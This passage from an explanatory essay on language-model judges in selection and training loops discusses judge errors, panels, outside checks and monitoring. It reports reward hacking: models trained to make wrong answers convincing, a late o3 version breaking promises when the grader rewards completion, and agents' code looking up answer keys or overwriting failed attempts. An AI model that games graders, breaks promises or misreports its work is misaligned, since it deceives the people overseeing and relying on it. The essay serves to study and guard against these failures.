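AI ideas scored higher than human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower afterwards, and their scores fell significantly more on each. The reversal is less certain than the larger drop, because the differences after execution were not significant when the researchers counted each idea once. In most cases, an idea's score before execution was only weakly related to its score afterwards. Among AI ideas, those that had seemed more exciting tended to be less exciting once someone had tried them.

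Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see the results and any missing comparisons. Some AI proposals had also appealed to reviewers by promising expensive studies with human participants, which the researchers later replaced with automatic tests. Excluding the six ideas changed in this way did not alter the conclusions.

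The reviewers in both stages were people, so the study doesn't measure the accuracy of model judges. It shows that even experts have trouble predicting from a proposal how well an idea will work, and a model reading the same proposal also has no information about the results. The ideas were all about prompting and came from a 2024 model, so newer models or other fields could produce a smaller gap.

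A model judge had already helped select the AI ideas from a large pool before the experts saw them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that the AI system generated 4,000 initial ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament. If the experts liked the same surface features as the model judge, the winner's curse would predict a larger drop for these ideas than for the human ones. But the study did not also execute a random sample of unranked AI ideas, so it can't show how much of the drop the tournament caused.

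### Verdicts used as training data

The effects above occur without any change to the generator's weights. If a developer also trains the generator on the judge's verdicts, the generator can learn to make the errors that the judge tends to prefer, even on the first attempt.

#### Training on a model's own verdicts

In self-rewarding training, one model writes several answers, judges them, and trains to make answers like the accepted ones more likely. Zhou tested this on grade-school mathematics with Qwen3-4B and instructed the model to answer without extended reasoning so that it would make more mistakes. The judge had no answer key. The last four rows of the table come from one of three training runs.

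| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Correct answers | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers accepted by the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Wrong answers accepted by Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Wrong answers accepted by Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Wrong answers accepted by all three | 44% | 55% |

The training made wrong answers more convincing but did not raise accuracy. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward instead of the judge's verdicts, accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the judge did not become more lenient. This suggests that the verdicts caused the problem, not the training method.

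Judges from other model families, which were not used in the training, also accepted the new errors. After training, all three judges accepted wrong answers to 255 questions where they had not all accepted the earlier answer. For 117 of those questions, none of the three had accepted it. The blind spot was therefore partly a general tendency to accept plausible answers, and a panel of different models would not have removed it.

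The amount by which a judge overstates accuracy follows directly from its two kinds of error. If *a* is the share of correct answers, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *r* the share of correct answers that it rejects, then:

share accepted − share correct = (1 − *a*)*f* − *ar*

This gap can be at most 1 − *a*, the share of wrong answers. For a generator that is right 20% of the time, the limit is 80 points, and the gap in the experiment reached 74. When the same model could reason at length and was right about 84% of the time, the gap was only nine points. Training doesn't always widen the gap, even when there is room for it to grow. With Gemma 3 12B as both generator and judge, the judge became more lenient in three of five runs but not in the other two.

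Other experiments have produced cruder exploits. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model's answers shrank to openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with no reasoning after them. A 72-billion-parameter judge kept rewarding these openers even though it had a reference solution to compare them with. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model trained against a small judge learned to write long, repetitive replies. Adding a reward based on length led to other exploits. All of these exploits worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, a much stronger judge not used in training.

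#### Tournaments as a source of rewards

Some recent systems train on rankings instead of single scores. The generator produces a group of answers to each prompt, and a tournament among them determines their rewards. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses this method for long-form writing, on the grounds that relative judgements are more stable than separate scores. More stable judgements have less random error, but a judge that always prefers longer answers would also give stable rankings, and training would reinforce that preference.

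The results of tournament-based training are hard to interpret if a model judge also evaluates them. *ArenaRL* (2026) trained models for travel planning, research reports and other writing, and measured success by win rates and scores from language models. Higher win rates show that training satisfied judges of this kind, but not how much of the improvement people would notice.

#### Learning what the grader wants

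A model can exploit a judge without knowing what the judge rewards, because training strengthens whatever scored well. It may also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and providing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this strategy in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training.

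Researchers trained two copies of each model version on invented documents. One copy's documents described an automated grader that preferred one style of code and another party, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, that preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies follow the grader's preference, the grader has more influence on the model than the other party does. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices between other parties changed comparatively little. The trend toward the grader was clear on some tests but weak or uncertain on others.

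The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completing the task | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version produced both the least and the most honest results in the table, depending on what it had learned about the grader. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify a report.

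This training run aimed to improve the model's capabilities, not to rank its answers in a tournament, so the results don't show that ranking loops have the same effect. They do suggest a further risk in training on a judge's verdicts. A model that has learned to look for graders' preferences could do the same with a new judge, instead of having to discover each of that judge's weaknesses by trial and error.

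### When the judge is right more often than not

The same mechanism amplifies a judge's knowledge when the judge favours correct answers. If the judge in the first example were right in 60% of mixed matches instead of 40%, a knockout among eight candidates would raise the chance of a correct answer from 20% to 31% with one comparison per match, and to 41% with five. Likewise, Chen and colleagues' knockout gained far more accuracy on questions where the judge seemed to be right more often than not.

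Stronger judges also seem harder to exploit. *RLSR* (2025) describes self-rewarding experiments in which models quickly learned to fool small judges with misleading calculations and formatting, while GPT-4o resisted. The essay experiment also suggests this, since revision had a smaller effect with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. Current judges are much more capable than either, and the best are right on nearly all of the JudgeBench pairs.

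Those are ordinary pairs, however, and a loop raises the share of unusual ones. In the example with polished errors, the judge's accuracy started at 82.5% but fell below chance by the later rounds. A better judge has fewer blind spots, but whether the loop reaches them depends on how many candidates it tries and how long it revises.

A judge has the fewest opportunities to prefer a wrong answer when the generator is usually right. It has the most opportunities on problems near the limit of the generator's ability, including proposing new research hypotheses, most of which are probably false. A good judge would also help the loop most on these problems.

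## Ways to limit the judge's errors

### Panels of different models

A common way to reduce a judge's errors is to ask several judges and follow the majority. How much this helps depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each pick the correct candidate 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 34.3% of pairs and exactly two are right on another 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one judge. If they give a single shared verdict on 40% of pairs and judge independently on the rest, the majority is right about 75% of the time.

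Real panels have about this much overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent judges:

effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. The nine judges count as about 2.2 independent ones, and at this correlation an unlimited number would count as only 2.6. On a second task, choosing the better of two responses, the nine counted as 2.0. The panel was right on 92.7% of those pairs, while its best member was right on 95.5%.

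However, a developer needs labelled examples to know which judge is best. Without them, a panel can still be a sensible choice. On the sentence task, the panel scored 72.0%, while its average member scored about 68%. But 9.1% of its unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the members' errors had been independent. Some of those questions may be ambiguous, because the "right" answer was the one that most of 100 people chose.

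More capable models tend to share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy, and also found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled the judges' own.

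More recent models still fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, about twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The figure rests on only 17 problems, but no vote among these models could have solved them. Errors in forecasting overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

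Choosing judges from different families helps less than the drop in correlation suggests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two judges both accept a false claim:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the judges' chances of accepting a false claim, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each judge accepts 30% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both accept the same false claim from 16.6% to 14.5%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each judge improves to accept only 25% of false claims, that chance falls to 13.0%.

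Those two correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of open models from the same family and from different families. Same-family pairs accepted the same false claims 9.8% of the time, and cross-family pairs did so 8.9% of the time. The verdicts came from simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With another type of classifier, the cross-family pairs did slightly worse.

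A panel of different models reduces errors peculiar to one model, such as a preference for its own family's wording, but keeps those that most models share. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), having another developer's model review research agents' work reduced the correlation between errors but did not remove it. Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised scoring models and language models made mistakes in the same places. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that a shared error cannot be detected from the judges' scores alone, because the judges agree when they make it. Detecting it requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

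### Outside checks

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, compared optimizing for a model's opinion with optimizing for measured results. Models proposed claims about how design changes affect a neural network's accuracy. Tables of measured results covered every possible design, so a program could check each claim exactly. Another model repeatedly rewrote the procedure for proposing claims, in one version to raise Claude Opus's ratings for novelty and quality, and in the other to raise the number of true claims that other models had not expected.

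With Claude Sonnet as the generator on one benchmark, 79% of claims were true before optimisation. The procedure tuned to results raised this to 83%, while the one tuned to the judge's ratings lowered it to 43%. Across three generators and two benchmarks, tuning to the judge cut the share of true claims by 46% to 68%. The judge-tuned procedure banned two kinds of claims as too obvious, and these were the kinds most often true. The size of the drop may not be typical, because the evidence comes from only one such procedure and the judge's instructions rewarded novelty.

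#### What running the code catches

The preprint *A Society of AI Scientists* (November 2026) provides a much larger test of agents checking one another's work. Maier (2026) writes in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that 936 agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies, with code and data, and reviewing them. Reviewers who saw only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. They had trouble telling hidden weaknesses from disclosed ones. In another test, all 21 text-only judges failed a basic check involving text with its words scrambled.

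Reading the code worked better. An agent editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each. One program looked up the answer key, and another overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. A guest editor then turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned a study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The text-only reviews therefore contained useful suspicions, but running the scripts showed which ones overturned a conclusion.

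Agents were less reliable at interpreting results than at recomputing them. When they recomputed main findings from saved output files, every claim they tested matched. Yet 68% of 552 abstracts reporting null results treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. Agents also plotted thousands of errors caused by usage limits as a "collapse" of self-improvement, a misreading that can occur even when the plotted numbers are reproducible.

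*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) found the same pattern in five drafts by research agents. A reviewer reran all five and reproduced the reported numbers, but one draft had taken both its ground truth and the labels it was auditing from the same database. In another, control runs with scrambled data changed the results as much as the real data did.

Papers can also misdescribe code that runs correctly. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) compared AI-written papers with their code and records, and found mismatches between paper and code in 52% of the relevant checks. Typical errors were small, such as reporting ten runs when there had been nine. Checks for hard-coded results found them only 1% of the time.

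#### Proofs, experiments and incomplete tests

A proof checker is stricter than most tests, but it certifies only the formal statement it receives. A person or another model still has to confirm that this statement matches the claimed theorem. In *No. 036*, Torres (2026) points to a gap of this kind in OpenAI's preprint on matrix multiplication.

Experiments have a similar limit, because a measured gain applies only to the conditions tested. A loop that tunes a method on one data set should therefore test the method on others before building on it.

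An incomplete test can let incorrect programs through. Suppose a test passes every correct program and 5% of incorrect ones. If 20% of the generator's programs are correct, 83% of those that pass are correct. On a harder task where only 1% are correct, this falls to 17%, and producing more candidates does not raise it. A generator that sees the test results can make the problem worse by revising its programs to fit the test. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) warns of a similar risk in research, where agents rewarded for passing checks could propose narrow studies that pass trivially, though it did not test this. Hiding some tests from the generator makes such exploits easier to detect.

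### Monitoring the loop

Outside checks are often too slow or expensive to run on every candidate. A cheaper safeguard is a held-out judge, which scores a sample of outputs in each round but does not affect which outputs the loop keeps. Its scores and comments must also stay out of the generator's prompts.

A gap between the two judges' scores is informative because the loop favours candidates that the selecting judge overrates, but not those that the held-out judge overrates, unless the judges share errors. Suppose a loop keeps the best of 100 candidates, and the selecting judge's errors vary as much as true quality does. The winner's score is then about 3.5 standard deviations of true quality above average, half from quality and half from error. A held-out judge with independent errors scores the winner only about 1.8 above average, so the gap of about 1.8 measures the selecting judge's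 error. If the judges share half of their error variance, the held-out score rises to 2.7 above average and the gap shrinks to 0.9, although the true gain is still 1.8.

Some gap between the selecting judge's score and the held-out judge's score is normal in any loop with a noisy judge. The clearest sign of over-optimisation is that the selecting judge's score keeps rising while the held-out judge's score levels off or falls. A small gap is weaker evidence that the loop is not over-optimising, because both judges may miss the same flaws.

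The experiment by Yang and Shi shows both the value and the limits of using a second judge. When Opus rated the outputs again, it scored the procedure tuned to its ratings 0.46 to 1.92 points above the baseline, on a scale with a maximum of 20. GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the tuning, scored it only 0 to 0.33 points above the baseline. The gap between the two judges' scores was a sign of trouble, but even GPT-6 Astra's total did not fall, although the share of true claims had dropped by roughly half or more.

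#### Planted pairs and human comparisons

The system can measure the judge's accuracy directly by mixing in planted pairs, in which one candidate is known to be better, such as a correct solution and a copy with one inserted error. The judge isn't told which pairs are planted. If it gets 50 out of 50 independent pairs right, its error rate on similar pairs is probably below about 6%. The planted pairs should resemble the loop's latest candidates, because a judge that recognises obvious errors may still miss subtle ones.

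Gorbett and colleagues describe a test that uses planted claims and does not need labels. A judge considers two complementary claims separately, such as that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. If the judge accepts both, it must be wrong about one. If two judges each accept both claims, they share an error. In the researchers' experiments, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models' written answers both accepted. The test misses cases where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, since those verdicts are consistent.

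Human comparisons can catch errors that most models share, especially blind comparisons of early and late leaders from the same run. In most loops, people can practically compare only a small sample of the outputs. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a system that wrote 86 papers, of which human reviewers read 33.

These checks need repeating because the candidates change. In *PromptOps* (2026), judges lost accuracy when the material they judged changed, and recalibration restored only part of the lost accuracy. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) recommends reporting how many verdicts change when another developer's judge does the task, and how many change when the same judge repeats it. If the two figures are close, much of the apparent disagreement between judges is random error.

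#### Diversity among the leaders

A loop can also converge on one early winner. In experiments that Maier describes, agents explored less and converged on the early leader when they could see their peers' scores.

A simple measure of diversity among the top candidates is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of each line of descent. Suppose seven of the top ten candidates are revisions of one original, and the other three have separate origins. The result is 1/(0.7² + 3 × 0.1²), or about 1.9 effective lines, compared with ten if every candidate had a separate origin. Low diversity may not be a mistake, since good answers may resemble one another. But if the judge has overrated the common ancestor, most of the top candidates may have the same flaw.

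### Selecting more cautiously

The simplest way to rely less on a judge is to use fewer candidates or rounds. Another is to choose at random from the top few candidates instead of always taking the top one. The table shows how this would affect the earlier example, in which quality and ordinary errors have equal variance and one candidate in 1,000 may have a feature that makes the judge greatly overrate it. The figures are expected gains in quality over a single answer, in standard deviations.

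| Candidates | Judge's errors | Top candidate | Random choice from top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Ordinary only | 1.77 | 1.43 |
| 100 | Rare extreme errors too | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | Ordinary only | 2.29 | 2.02 |
| 1,000 | Rare extreme errors too | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| 10,000 | Ordinary only | 2.72 | 2.49 |
| 10,000 | Rare extreme errors too | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Choosing at random from the judge's top five candidates loses 8% to 19% of the gain when the judge makes only ordinary errors. When a pool of 1,000 candidates may contain a few extreme errors, random choice nearly doubles the gain. With 10,000 candidates it is useless, because extreme errors fill the top five. If such errors are possible, stopping at 100 candidates is much safer.

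*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* offers a more systematic method, which draws the answer at random, favouring high scores but with a penalty for moving too far from what the generator normally produces. Unlike ordinary best-of-N, it does not get worse as the pool of answers grows, and it achieves the best possible guarantee in the paper's framework. The penalty has to suit the size of the scorer's errors, so a labelled sample is useful here too.

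#### Penalties and abstention

With several judges, a system can subtract a penalty for disagreement from each candidate's average score. Suppose three judges give one candidate 9, 9 and 3, and all give another 6.5. The first candidate has the higher average, 7 against 6.5. If the system subtracts half the standard deviation, the first candidate's score falls to about 5.6 and the second wins. This helps if the same trick misled two judges, but it rejects the better candidate if the third judge misread it. It doesn't correct an error that all three judges share.

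When its judges disagree, a system can also abstain and ask a person or run an outside check. On the sentence task, Kohli's panel was right 90.9% of the time when it was unanimous and 63.1% when it was not. But only 319 of 1,000 verdicts were unanimous, so this rule would refer more than two thirds of the cases to a person or an outside check. The "no preference" option that Guan and Du give their judges serves a similar purpose for a single comparison.

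Cautious rules for accepting changes do not always improve the final result. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored best on a small set of questions. Most rewrites after the first were harmful. One cautious rule weighed the evidence for each change statistically, and another confirmed the chosen version in a second test. Neither did better than simply accepting whichever version scored higher. Using more questions for selection helped on one task but not on grade-school math.

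A stopping rule limits the number of rounds without fixing it in advance. For example, the loop could stop when the held-out score has not improved for two rounds and return the version with the highest score. The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate quality, which is another winner's curse, so a fair estimate of the final version's quality requires fresh tasks.

### Choosing a method for a new task

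A small labelled sample can show whether a new task needs a single answer, a vote, a tournament or a debate. For example, a team that has 150 technical questions with known short answers could use 100 to choose a method and set the other 50 aside.

1. **Look for an outside check.** If a program can test the answers cheaply, the team should run it on every candidate and use a judge only to choose among those that pass. In this example, no such program exists.
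2. **Measure the room for improvement.** The generator writes eight candidates per question. A single answer is right 52% of the time, and at least one of the eight is right on 80 questions. Choosing among these candidates can therefore score at most 80% on the sample, with a 95% interval of about 71% to 87% for similar questions. If the limit had been 55%, a better generator would have been a wiser investment than a better judge.
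3. **Test the judge.** Seventy questions have both correct and incorrect candidates. The team takes one mixed pair from each and finds that the judge picks the correct candidate in 60 of them, or 86%, with the order chosen at random. If accuracy had been close to 50%, the team could have tried another judge, or given this one a critique of each candidate, before considering a tournament.
4. **Run the methods with similar budgets.** The knockout uses eight calls to write candidates and 14 for its seven matches, with each match in both orders. The debate has seven agents and two rounds of revision.

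| Method | Model calls per question | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 52 |
| Vote | 22 | 61 |
| Knockout | 22 | 73 |
| Debate | 21 | 62 |

5. **Compare the results question by question.** The knockout is right on 16 questions that the vote gets wrong, and wrong on four that the vote gets right. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. Debate corrects nine of the vote's errors but introduces eight new ones, so there is no good evidence that it is better.
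6. **Confirm the choice on the 50 remaining questions.** The knockout's score of 73 is probably a little too high, because the team picked the best of several results. If its lead over the vote largely disappears on the new questions, the vote is the better choice because it does not depend on a judge.

The single answer would be the better choice if a gain of 21 points did not justify 22 times as many calls. Debate would be worth reconsidering if it often solved questions that all eight original candidates got wrong, since a tournament cannot do that.

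The team should also examine the seven questions on which the knockout rejected every correct candidate. If the wrong answers that won have something in common, such as a confident but unsupported figure, the team can plant similar pairs among the real comparisons to test the judge once the system is in use.

Voting is rarely an option for essays or research proposals. Their labels can come from people who compare each method's output with a single answer without knowing which is which, or from experiments if the team can afford them.
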